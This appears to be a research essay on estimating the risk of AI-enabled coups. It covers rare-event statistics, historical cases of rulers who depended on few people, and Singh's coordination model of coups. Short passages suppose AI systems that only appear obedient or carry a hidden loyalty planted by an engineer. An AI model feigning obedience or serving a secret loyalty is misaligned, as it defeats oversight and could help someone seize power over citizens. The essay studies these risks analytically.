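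With an automated army, the generals could remain as committed to democracy as ever while the machines obeyed someone else. Treisman's model would still put the American hazard at about 1 in 2,500, because automation wouldn't immediately change its predictors, such as a country's income, growth and years of democracy.

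## How can a probability be put on an event that has never happened?

Treisman could estimate the American risk of democratic breakdown because poorer and younger democracies had broken down before. But a forecaster who asks only about successful military coups in old, rich democracies has no past events to use. Suppose the record covers forty such countries for fifty years each, or 2,000 country-years without a successful coup. These round numbers are illustrative, but the real record is probably about that size.

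Dividing zero coups by 2,000 gives a probability of zero, which can't be right. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, point out that a record with no occurrences indicates a low probability but doesn't mean the event is impossible. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) describes the same mistake in forecasts of airline demand, where setting the rate to zero for a route with no requests so far rules out every future request.

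### Why ordinary regression fails

Logistic regression has the same problem. In the simplest version, every country-year has the same score s, and the best-fitting score is the one that makes the observed record most likely. A score of −5 gives a 0.67% chance of a coup each year, which would make a record of 2,000 country-years without a coup about a one-in-700,000 event. The chance of that record rises to 51% at −8, 91% at −10 and 99% at −12. Lowering the score always improves the fit, so there is no best score. The software lowers the score until it reaches some built-in limit, and the probability it reports depends on that limit.

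Adding countries that have had coups solves only part of the problem. If one column marks old, rich democracies and no row with that mark contains a coup, the estimated weight on the column goes to minus infinity. Statisticians call this separation, and Rainey (2016), in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, calls the resulting estimates implausible. Some researchers give each country its own constant to allow for lasting differences between countries, but that makes things worse here because such models drop every country that has never had a coup. Cook, Hays and Franzese (2020) set out to fix this problem in *Fixed effects in rare events data*.

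Even when a few events exist, logistic regression tends to underestimate their probability. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, explain why with a simple picture. Thousands of quiet years show clearly how high the risk factors can go without a coup. A handful of coups shows much less clearly how low the risk factors can be when one happens, because the least likely coup in a small sample is usually not the least likely one possible. The model therefore draws its dividing line too far towards the coups. For a simple model, King and Zeng give a rough formula for the error in the constant part of the score, where p̄ is the average probability and n the number of observations:

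error ≈ (p̄ − 0.5) / [n × p̄ × (1 − p̄)]

With 2,000 country-years and an average risk of 0.5%, or ten expected coups, the score is about 0.05 too low and the estimated probability about 5% too small. With one expected coup, the score is 0.5 too low and the probability about 40% too small. The correction adjusts the ordinary estimate, so it can't be used when there have been no coups.

King and Zeng also recommend a cheaper way to collect data, since each event provides far more information than each year without one. Their dataset on war had 303,814 observations, one for each pair of countries in each year, and only 1,042 recorded a pair at war. Researchers could keep all of those and a small random sample of the rest, then spend the savings on better measurements. Coup forecasters could use this method to fill in the missing data on military manpower, but it can't create events in a group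 that has none.

The statistician David Firth devised a penalty that does produce an answer with no events. It rewards predictions for being closer to one half, which stops the score from running away. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, show that in a simple table of two groups, the penalty is equivalent to adding half an event and half a non-event to each group. More generally, the average prediction is very roughly

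(k + (m + 1)/2) / (N + m + 1)

where k is the number of events, m the number of predictors and N the number of observations. For 2,000 quiet country-years and no predictors, this gives 0.025%. With nine predictors it gives 0.25%. The forecaster has learned nothing new about coups, and the estimate has risen tenfold because the table has more columns. Puhr and colleagues offer two modifications that force the average prediction to match the observed share of events. They are useful when there are a few events, but with none they would bring the average back to zero.

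Firth's method can reverse the direction of an effect. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, illustrates this with data on wars between pairs of countries. Pairs in which both countries had nuclear weapons fought no wars in 805 observations, while the other pairs fought 62 wars in about 455,000. Adding half an event to each group raises the nuclear pairs' rate from zero to 0.06% and leaves the others' rate at about 0.01%. The method therefore makes the nuclear pairs look several times more likely to fight.

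A coup forecaster could face the same problem with the first automated armies. Suppose the data held 3,000 country-years of ordinary armies with 45 coup attempts, and 20 country-years of automated armies with none. Firth's method would estimate a risk of 1.5% a year for ordinary armies and 2.4% for automated ones. The second estimate would be higher only because the automated group was so small. Beiser-McGrath prefers a starting assumption centred on no effect, which keeps the estimated effect in the right direction. When he tried it on data about economic sanctions and war, his result closely resembled the starting assumption, because the data contained so little information about the effect. The same result for automation would accurately reflect the lack of data, but it would not help a forecaster much.

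### Three estimates from a clean record

Without predictors, a model gives every country-year the same chance of a coup, p, so the chance of n country-years in a row without a coup is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. For 2,000 country-years without a coup, it gives 0.15%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no coups in that period would be below 5%.

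The rule gives an upper limit. To get a best estimate, Bayesian statisticians start with a belief about p before seeing the data, called a prior, and then update it. A common family of priors gives this estimate after k events in n observations:

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The prior works as if the forecaster had already seen a events and b quiet years. Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which means a = b = 1. With no coups, his rule gives 1/2,002, or 0.05%. The Jeffreys prior uses a = b = ½ and gives half that. Firth's 0.025% comes from the same assumption.

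| Method | Formula with no events | Annual risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (upper limit) | 3/n | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| Laplace's rule | 1/(n + 2) | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5/(n + 1) | 0.025% | 0.25% |

More quiet years would lower all three numbers, but Laplace's estimate would stay about twice the Jeffreys one. Both priors are meant to have little influence on the result, so many statisticians call them "noninformative", a label that Winkler and colleagues show is misleading when there are no events. A small enough value of a brings the estimate as close to zero as anyone likes. Both priors also put half their weight on values of p above 50%, which amounts to assuming, before any data, that a coup in a rich democracy is as likely as not in any given year.

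Winkler and colleagues recommend using any relevant knowledge. In their example, 167 patients have received a new drug for X-ray imaging and none has had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the rate of such reactions. But doctors know that the old drug caused them in 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on that figure gives an estimate of 0.022%, with an upper limit of 0.11%. The result depends far more on the old drug's record than on the choice of formula.

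The rule of three gives the highest number, but it isn't always the cautious choice. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, warn that its pessimism builds up when someone combines several such numbers. They suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate, which would be 0.02% here. A high estimate of one risk can also lead to a low estimate of another. Smith, who co-wrote the Winkler paper, had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper limit for the false-positive rate, but 5.3% using the Winkler paper's best estimate. Similarly, a forecaster who uses 0.15% as the risk of a coup without AI will understate how much AI adds to it.

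### Which country-years count?

The choice of reference class, the set of past cases the forecaster treats as comparable, matters more than the choice of formula. The totals in the first three rows of this table are illustrative.

| Reference class | Events | Country-years | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, rich democracies, successful coups | 0 | 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.025% |
| Same countries, failed attempts included (France 1961) | 1 | 2,000 | 0.10% | 0.075% |
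| Old democracies, rich or not, successful coups (Chile 1973) | 1 | 2,500 | 0.08% | 0.06% |
| United States alone, 1950–2025, successful coups | 0 | 76 | 1.3% | 0.65% |
| Countries with automated armies | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Counting only American history gives a risk for America about 26 times higher than including the other rich democracies, although neither record contains a successful coup. The last row is absurd as a forecast, but it follows from the formulas. If past armies are not comparable to automated ones, there is no record to update on, so the estimate is the prior.

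All these calculations, like logistic regression in its usual form, treat each country-year as an independent draw, but real years aren't independent. France in 1986 had mostly the same officers, constitution and allies as in 1985, so a second year without a coup added little evidence. Democracies also share conditions, such as the alliance with the United States that many have had since the 1940s.

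Suppose, as an extreme example, that all the risk comes from a worldwide crisis that strikes once a century on average and topples half of the democracies. Each country's average risk is then 0.5% a year, ten times Laplace's estimate. If country-years were independent, the chance of seeing no coups in 2,000 of them at that risk would be less than 1 in 20,000. But because countries share the crises, there is about a 60% chance of no crisis, and therefore no coups, in fifty years. Data from forty countries over the same fifty years can therefore be much closer to one observation than to 2,000.

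Counting by decade instead of by year wouldn't solve this, because Laplace's rule would give 1/202 per decade, which is still about 0.05% a year. The forecaster has to decide how much countries' risks rise and fall together, and a record without coups provides almost no evidence about that.

### Borrowing from other countries and from near misses

Forecasters can combine America's record with those of other countries, a method called partial pooling. The airline paper gives the estimate for a unit with no events as a/(b + S), where S is the length of the unit's own record, a/b is the group's average rate, and b determines how much weight the group gets. A unit with a short record gets an estimate close to the group's average, and a longer record without events lowers the estimate but never to zero.

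The United States has had no successful coup in the 76 years since 1950. Suppose a forecaster combines that record with the coup rate of a group of countries, giving the group's rate as much weight as 100 years of American history. If the group is all countries, with a recent rate of about 0.75 successful coups per 100 years, the American estimate is 0.75 coups in 176 years, or 0.43% a year. If the group is old, rich democracies, with a rate of 0.05 per 100 years, the estimate is 0.03% a year. Pooling reduces the influence of a single short record, but the forecaster still has to choose a group. *Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics* (2018), which applies the method to crime in towns, states the condition that nothing known in advance should mark out some units as more prone to the event than others. Coup forecasters already know a good deal that marks some countries as more prone to coups,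 and automation might soon be another such factor.

Events that nearly happened also provide information. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) estimates the chance that one person's vote would decide an American presidential election. There had been only about fifty elections, too few to count the cases directly. Gelman (2005), in an article of the same title, recalls that political scientists and economists had tended to use pure theory instead, for example by treating votes as coin flips. The 1998 paper used forecasting models fitted to real elections. Close elections are much more common than tied ones, and they can be used to estimate how often a tie should occur.

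The equivalent for coups is to estimate separately the chance of an attempt and the chance that it succeeds. With the Jeffreys prior and the one attempt, in France in 1961, the chance of an attempt in an old, rich democracy is about 0.075% a year. About half of all attempts worldwide succeed, which would make the risk of a successful coup 0.037% a year. If the forecaster instead uses only the French attempt, which failed, the Jeffreys estimate of the chance of success is 25%, and the risk falls to 0.019%. Both results are close to the simple estimates, which is mildly reassuring, although they come from almost the same data.

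Splitting the event into steps also helps show what automation could change. Machines might obey orders that the conscripts in Algeria refused. If automation made every attempt succeed, the probability would rise fourfold, from 0.019% to 0.075%. Any larger increase would require more attempts, which is quite possible, since plotters who expect to win have more reason to try.

Near misses are less helpful if AI lets plotters work almost unnoticed, because fewer might be recorded even as the danger rose. Forecasters would then also need evidence that coup datasets don't record, such as the discovery of an AI system with a hidden loyalty or a leader's failed attempt to gain sole control of military software.

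### A prior for something unprecedented

Tom Davidson faced a similar problem before he worked on AI-enabled coups. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he tried to estimate when someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Researchers had been trying since 1956 without success. Applying Laplace's rule to 64 failed years gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year, and about a 20% chance by 2036.

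The trouble is where Laplace's rule starts. It implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. If each month counts as a trial instead of each year, the ten-year figure becomes 99%. Davidson's alternative lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, written as 1/N, and the number of "virtual successes" v, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. After n failures, the chance on the next trial is

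1 / (N + n/v)

The forecaster must also decide when to start counting and what counts as a trial. To estimate the first-trial probability, Davidson looked at several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a scientific field was trying to build and inventions that transformed work. He thought each comparison was weak on its own but hoped that several together would narrow the range. He settled on 1/1,000 to 1/100 for a calendar year, with 1/300 in the middle. That middle value, with one virtual success, gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. When he also counted trials by researchers' time and computing power, his central estimate was 8%, with plausible values from 1% to 18%. The method is only a starting point because, by design, it leaves out evidence about how close researchers are to AGI.

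For AI-enabled coups, it makes sense to start counting when AI can first do the work of the people a coup needs. AI cannot yet do that work in any country's armed forces, so n is 0 and the estimate is 1/N. The 2,000 quiet country-years do not enter the formula. They might still influence the choice of N, because they show that people rarely try to seize power by force in rich democracies, but the forecaster would have to decide by how much.

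The formula shows how fast experience could change the estimate. Suppose a forecaster starts at 1% a year, with one virtual success, and ten countries then run automated armies for ten years without a coup. Those 100 country-years would lower the estimate to 0.5%. If the starting estimate were 0.1%, the same record would lower it only to 0.09%. Davidson acknowledges that a constant chance of success on each trial is unrealistic. This would be a particular problem for coups if armies automated gradually, because the early years would be the safest and the estimate would fall as the danger grew.

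### When the model itself may be wrong

Treisman put the American risk of any democratic breakdown, coup or otherwise, below 1 in 3,000 a year. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take a number like that at face value. A calculated probability is only the chance of the event if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Writing X for the event and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

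P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader gives it a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

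Serious flaws in scientific papers are more common than retractions. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that top journals get. Physicists argued in 1999 that a new American particle collider had less than a two in a billion chance per year of setting off a reaction that would destroy the Earth. Their argument took about thirty steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would make a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. The argument did have a flaw, because it relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety. Nobody would be around to observe a destroyed Earth, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Nobody published a correction until the collider had been running for five years, and the corrected argument supported an even lower risk.

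Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in a theory, in the model built on it and in the calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, and his error was in the theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats rock. A coup forecaster is in a better position than Kelvin because Forethought has already identified the assumption that could fail, which is that seizing a state takes many people.

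Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI has already removed that need, and that the annual risk would then be 1%. The total is

0.95 × 1/3,000 + 0.05 × 1% = 0.032% + 0.05% ≈ 0.08%

The total is about 1 in 1,200 (0.08%), roughly two and a half times Treisman's figure, and about 60% of it comes from the case in which AI has changed the rules. Refining the old model would therefore make little difference. If better data showed that the risk without AI was ten times lower than Treisman thought, the total would fall only to 0.05%.

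The argument depends on the chance of a flaw and the chance of the event given a flaw both being fairly large. In the one-in-a-billion example, each is one in a thousand. Those figures would add a risk of one in a million, which is 0.3% of Treisman's estimate. Ord and colleagues say that the adjustment matters only when the original estimate is very low, and 1 in 3,000 isn't very low by their standards. General human fallibility is therefore not enough to overturn Treisman's number. That would take a specific reason to think his model will fail, and a high risk if it does.

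An error could also mean the risk is lower, since AI might make coups harder, for example if machines reliably refused illegal orders. But a risk of 1 in 3,000 has much more room to rise than to fall. If there were also a 5% chance that AI made coups impossible, the total would still be about 0.08%.

Another objection is that the argument would rule out every action, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that a dropped pencil has no plausible way of doing so, and that *not* dropping it might just as well destroy the world. Forethought describes how AI could make a coup easier, so this reply doesn't apply to its concern. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a related objection, that a big enough claimed disaster could justify any precaution, however improbable the disaster, and answers that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster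 are far from tiny.

Independent arguments can reduce the danger of relying on a flawed one. Physicists defending the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, gave three reasons not to fear black holes, so that if one was wrong, the others might still hold. Coup forecasters have several reasons to think rich democracies are safe, including their lack of past coups, their wealth and the loyalty of their officers. But these aren't independent when it comes to AI, because automation could undermine all of them at once. Forethought's proposed limit on how much military AI one person may control would be a more independent reason, if armies adopted it.

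The weakest part of the calculation is the risk if AI has changed the rules. Ord and colleagues concede that for the collider "we really have very little idea" what the corresponding number should be, and the same is true here. The 5% and the 1% come from judgement, and reasonable people could give very different values:

| Chance that AI has changed the rules | Total if the risk is then 0.1% a year | Total if 1% | Total if 10% |
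|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.034% | 0.043% | 0.13% |
| 5% | 0.037% | 0.08% | 0.53% |
| 20% | 0.047% | 0.23% | 2.0% |

The totals differ by a factor of about sixty, although they all use the same historical estimate. The old model accounts for nearly all of the risk in the top left corner and almost none in the bottom right, so the method shows where the uncertainty lies but does not remove any of it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that risk managers often have to work with rough and disputed numbers like these, because doing nothing is also a choice. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) concludes that judges should ask how likely a low estimate is to be wrong before relying on it, and the same applies to forecasters.

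Waiting won't settle the inputs quickly. If a forecaster starts with a 5% chance that AI has changed how power can be seized, and a 1% annual risk of a seizure if it has, ten years without one would lower the 5% only to about 4.6%. Finding out who can give orders to a country's autonomous weapons, and whether anyone else can stop them, could change that estimate much more in far less time.

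## Does older history offer a closer comparison than modern coups?

Forecasters have no automated armies to study, but many past rulers needed the cooperation of relatively few people because they had a small professional army, oil revenue or foreign guards. If the danger of AI is that a leader would no longer need most of the population, these rulers may be a closer comparison than the coup leaders in Powell and Thyne's dataset, who had to persuade soldiers to follow them.

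### Mass armies and the vote

A government that needs millions of soldiers has to give them some reason to fight. In a paper summarized in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that when states began replacing mercenaries with conscripts in the late 18th century, elites provided public goods, took less for themselves and promoted a shared national identity so that people would accept war. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) argues that conscripts fight well only if they have something to gain, so a ruling elite with a mass army may promise to redistribute income.

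In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) studied what made mass armies possible by comparing army sizes in war years before and after certain dates, using data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. After 1859, when railways first played a major part in a war, the share of the population in the army rose by about two percentage points. The 18th-century average had been 1.6%. Railways could supply millions of men, whereas earlier armies mostly fed themselves from the land they crossed. After 1970, as missiles made it possible to strike precisely from a distance, the share fell by about the same amount. The French Revolution, which many scholars credit with creating the mass army, made no clear difference across the thirteen powers.

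Technology therefore seems to have created a need for huge armies and later removed it, though the evidence for the removal is weaker because great powers have fought few wars since 1970. Onorato and colleagues didn't test whether large armies brought political rights. One of their results suggests that rights may also have led to larger armies. Democracies mobilized about 1.3 percentage points more of their population than other states, other things being equal, perhaps because citizens with rights are more willing to serve.

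*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) directly tested the link between conscription and voting rights. It studied 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote, and found 47 extensions of the vote to more men. Without conscription, the probability of an extension was about 1.5% a year, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 11.9% in wartime and 2.3% in peacetime, though the peacetime difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Conscription had no such link to votes for women, whom states rarely conscripted, so a general trend towards democracy probably doesn't explain the result. Britain fits the pattern, having introduced conscription during the First World War and given the vote to all men in 1918.

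But the same data show no link between conscription and transitions to democracy, the survival of democracy or coups. Conscripts helped carry out the Chilean coup of 1973, and Argentina had conscription through several coups. Ingesson and colleagues regard the French conscripts who refused to follow the rebel generals in Algeria as an exception. They suggest that conscripts don't always oppose a coup, that they struggle to coordinate a refusal, and that officers' attitudes matter more.

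This result is some evidence against Forethought's argument that soldiers' reluctance is a check on power. If ordinary soldiers have seldom stopped coups, replacing them with machines removes a weaker check than it seems to. However, the test compares conscripts with volunteers, and officers in either kind of army could still refuse to take part. Automating officers' work as well would be a much bigger change. Coups against democracies are also so rare that the test could have missed a modest protective effect.

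### Governments that live on oil

Forethought compares a government funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil or minerals. The usual argument about oil states is that rulers who don't need their citizens' taxes don't have to bargain with them, and can spend the oil money on loyal security forces. The political scientist Michael Ross found support for this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), a study of 113 states between 1971 and 1997. States that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences.

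Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. Because a country might be both rich in oil and autocratic for reasons that predate the oil, they followed individual countries over time, with data going back to 1800. They found that countries that came to rely more on oil or minerals did not become more autocratic as a result. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that studying the whole period together obscured a change in the 1970s, when many governments took control of the oil industry from foreign companies that had kept much of the profit. After that, oil did seem to make autocracies less likely to become democratic.

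If Andersen and Ross are right, oil wealth weakens citizens only when the government gets the money. By analogy, AI profits would free a government from depending on its citizens only if it taxed or controlled the companies that earned them. If the companies kept the profits, the money would strengthen the executives Forethought worries about, and a forecaster could learn little about that from data on oil states.

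The evidence also mostly concerns autocracies that stayed autocratic and is much less informative about whether democracies fall. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it remained one.

Oil-rich rulers also depend on workers and soldiers. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut production by more than half. Despite his oil money and large, well-equipped army, the Shah couldn't hold on to power once enough people stopped cooperating. He fled in January 1979, and the army declared itself neutral the following month.

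### Hired, foreign and slave guards

Other rulers have tried to avoid relying on their own subjects by recruiting soldiers with no local ties. In the 9th century, the caliphs in Baghdad and later Samarra built up a guard of Turkish slave soldiers. Guardsmen murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil in 861, and the reigns of four more caliphs had ended by 870. In Egypt, slave soldiers known as Mamluks killed their sultan in 1250 and ruled the country for more than 250 years.

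Roman emperors had a similar problem with the Praetorian Guard, though for most of its history its members were neither foreigners nor slaves. In 193, the guards killed the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder, Didius Julianus. He ruled for about two months, until a general marched on Rome with legions from the Danube. The Guard was strong enough to install an emperor but too small to protect him from a much larger army.

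A modern case is the Comoros, an island state off East Africa. The French mercenary Bob Denard helped to overthrow its president in 1978, and his men then ran the guard of the new president, Ahmed Abdallah. Abdallah was shot dead during a meeting with Denard in 1989, and the mercenaries controlled the country until French troops arrived weeks later. A French court acquitted Denard of the murder. Powell and Thyne's list leaves out mercenaries, so anyone studying the risks of hired force has to look elsewhere for cases like this one.

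These stories may make guards seem more dangerous than they were, because chroniclers had more to write about when guards murdered a ruler than when they served him quietly for forty years. Hundreds of Swiss Guards died defending Louis XVI's palace in 1792. To estimate how dangerous guards were, a forecaster would need to know how many rulers relied on them and for how long.

*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney, 2013) compares how long Christian kings and Muslim rulers stayed in power. Their reigns were similar in length in the 8th century, but the kings later came to last longer. Blaydes and Chaney attribute this partly to how rulers raised armies. European kings relied on local lords, who could demand concessions, while Muslim rulers relied on imported slave soldiers and had less need to bargain with local elites. Depending on fewer people therefore seems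 to have made rulers less constrained but also less secure. European monarchies also settled on clearer rules of succession, which may have contributed to their kings' longer reigns.

If AI followed this pattern, plotters would have to fear their own machines. That could happen if an AI only appeared obedient, or if an engineer had given it a hidden loyalty. But a machine that really obeyed its owner would have no ambitions of its own, so it would lack the feature that made slave armies most dangerous to their owners. Forethought expects that a ruler could eventually use such machines to replace even his closest allies. The history of guards is therefore most useful for the case in which control of AI fails.

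### Could automation end democracy?

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) makes a broader argument about how elites depend on other people. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all were dictatorships until the past two centuries. Garfinkel draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to explain the change. Landowners had a lot to lose from democracy, because voters could easily divide up their land. Factories are harder to divide, and industrialists benefit from educated workers. Refusing democracy also became riskier for elites once people lived in cities, where they could organize a revolt, and served in mass armies, where they could refuse to fight.

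Garfinkel thinks full automation could reverse these changes. Like Forethought, he expects strikes to lose their force, and he adds that machines might suppress protests more effectively than soldiers. Many people might also depend on welfare payments, which would give voters more reason to demand radical redistribution. Elites, meanwhile, would no longer profit from an educated workforce. He concedes that automation could also help democracy. Elites might mind redistribution less in a much richer world, and machines that counted votes and enforced the law could protect elections from tampering, although such machines could protect a dictatorship equally well.

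He first gave an 80% chance that, a thousand years from now, a substantially smaller share of people would live in proper democracies than today, assuming people still exist and govern themselves. He later cut this to 65%, partly in response to readers' comments. If democracy is a trend that has lasted 200 years, Laplace's rule gives an 83% chance that it will end within the next thousand, which is close to his first figure. His estimate therefore depends heavily on how briefly democracy has been common, and it isn't an annual risk that a forecaster could apply to any one country.

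Stasavage, one of the researchers on mass armies, explains in Democracy Paradox's *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (2021) that early forms of democracy, in which rulers had to consult some of the people they governed, arose independently in many societies. Including these societies makes democracy look less like a recent fad. But Garfinkel quotes Stasavage's explanation that many of these early democracies disappeared partly because rulers found new ways to monitor production and it became harder for people to leave. This supports Garfinkel's concern, because those rulers had less need of their subjects' consent.

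A better reply is that a democracy can outlast the conditions that created it. Parties, courts and armies may all adapt to elections once people are used to them. *Why Democracies Survive* reports that between 1920 and 2019, economic development helped to sustain democracies, and that backsliding more often ended in survival than in breakdown. The history of armies also supports this reply. After 1970, the great powers' armies shrank to about the same share of the population as before railways, yet no wave of dictatorship followed among the rich democracies. British soldiers also kept the vote when they went home after 1918.

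Garfinkel doubts that democratic habits would last for centuries if the conditions that produced them disappeared. The reply is also based on countries that still needed workers and professional soldiers. It gives a good reason to expect that democracy would not collapse as soon as armies started to automate, but it is a much weaker forecast for a country where machines do nearly all the work.

### Two centuries of regime data

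Guards and oil money are hard to model, but forecasters can use data that go back much further than 1950. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, introduced the Historical Regimes Data, which cover more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and territories between 1789 and 2016. They define a regime as the formal or informal rules that determine who leads a country and how leaders stay in power. The data give the day each regime began and ended, where possible, and sort the endings into 14 types, including coups, self-coups, uprisings and defeat in war.

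The Historical Regimes Data fit AI-enabled seizures of power better than a list of coups does, because they include cases where a leader changes the rules to stay in office. But they also require more judgement. For the country-years that both datasets cover, a well-known alternative lists 487 regimes and the Historical Regimes Data list 925. The alternative lists Iran as a single regime from 1925 to 1979. Djuve and colleagues add a break at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and another at the coup of 1953, because the Shah ruled very differently afterwards.

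Djuve and colleagues found that breakdowns came in cycles over the two centuries. They also found that low income, slow growth and a mixture of democratic and autocratic institutions all made breakdown more likely. These relationships were clearest from the start of the First World War until a few years after the Cold War. The 19th century therefore adds many cases but may not add much predictive power, either because the causes of breakdown were different then or because the economic figures are worse.

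*Forecasting Regime Breakdown* (Djuve, 2025) describes models that forecast regime breakdowns up to three years ahead. The models draw on more than 230 years of history and over 2,000 regime changes, and give each country separate monthly forecasts for coups, self-coups, popular uprisings and government-led liberalization. Djuve calls them high-performing, but her abstract gives no accuracy figures and compares different sets of predictors rather than longer and shorter records. It would be easy to train one model on data since 1789 and another on data since 1946, then test both on the same recent decade. Until someone publishes such a test, there is no good evidence that longer records predict better.

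### A direction without a number

The older cases are closer to an AI-enabled coup in one important way, because rulers could do without people whose help others needed. But each kind of ruler still needed somebody:

| Kind of ruler | People the ruler could do without | People the ruler still needed |
|---|---|---|
| With a small professional army | Millions of conscripts | Soldiers, officials and taxpayers |
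| With oil money | Most taxpayers | Oil workers, soldiers and officials |
| With hired or slave guards | Local soldiers | The guards, and taxpayers to pay for them |
| With AI, as Forethought describes | Soldiers, officials and most workers | Perhaps a few engineers |

Every past ruler needed at least one of these groups. If soldiers could still stop a ruler who no longer needed taxpayers, losing one check may have little effect while others remain, and losing them all could have a much larger effect than the separate losses combined.

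The records are also worse than modern coup data. Onorato and colleagues estimated some population figures from the years before and after, and they warn that their source may overstate the size of China's forces. The cases are less independent than they look, since several great powers often fought in the same war. Researchers also disagree about causes, and the choice of years alone changed the apparent effect of oil.

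The closest thing to a usable number comes from Ingesson and colleagues, who found that the vote was about eight times as likely to be extended when a country with a conscript army was at war as when a country had no conscription. This does not mean that automation would make people eight times more likely to lose the vote, because governments may find it much harder to take a right away than to refuse it in the first place, and the study found no effect on the survival of democracy.

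Rulers who need fewer people tend to make fewer concessions to everyone else, so automation would probably weaken citizens' bargaining power. It is less clear that coups would become more common, because rulers who relied on a few armed men often lost power to those men. This history suggests that concentrated control of AI is more likely to raise the risk of self-coups than to lower it, but we can't tell from it whether the effect would be negligible or would multiply the risk many times over.

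## Can a model of how coups succeed stand in for missing data?

Forecasters could estimate how much automation would change the risk of a coup by building a mechanism-based model. Such a model represents the people who decide whether a coup succeeds, including what they want and know, and derives the outcome from their choices. A forecaster could replace half of the soldiers in the model with machines and calculate the result, even though no country has made that change.

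### Soldiers join the side they expect to win

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that coups succeed or fail depending on which side soldiers expect to win, because most try to join that side. Two other common explanations are that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, or that the more popular side wins, as in an election. Singh models the soldiers' choice with a standard game about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Similarly, officers may disagree about who should rule, but most would rather accept a ruler they dislike than fight their colleagues.

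Davidson explained to Filan that before a coup, even soldiers who hate the government obey it because they expect everyone else to. Plotters have to make them expect everyone else to go along with the coup instead. A general might call the commanders together, announce that everyone there has agreed to a coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Other plotters seize a radio station and make a believable claim of victory, which becomes more credible with each hour that passes without resistance. A tenth of an army can win this way even if the rest prefer the government, because it is dangerous for them to ask each other what they think.

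According to Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh drew on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. A broadcast can create common knowledge in a way that private messages to each barracks can't.

Singh supports his argument with data on coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and with fieldwork in Ghana, which had ten coups or attempts between 1967 and 1981, as Anderson notes in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016). Attempts by senior officers are much more likely to succeed than attempts from the middle or lower ranks. Singh argues that this is because senior officers can more easily persuade others that they will win. But a review in Australian Outlook points out that higher rank may bring more hard power, in which case the pattern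 would fit the battle theory equally well.

The Soviet coup attempt of August 1991 is better evidence for Singh's argument, because the plotters had both rank and force. All the high-level officers supported it, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, but it still failed. Singh blames the plotters' poor messaging. His interviews in Ghana help explain why coups are rarely bloody. Officers told him they were unwilling to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause.

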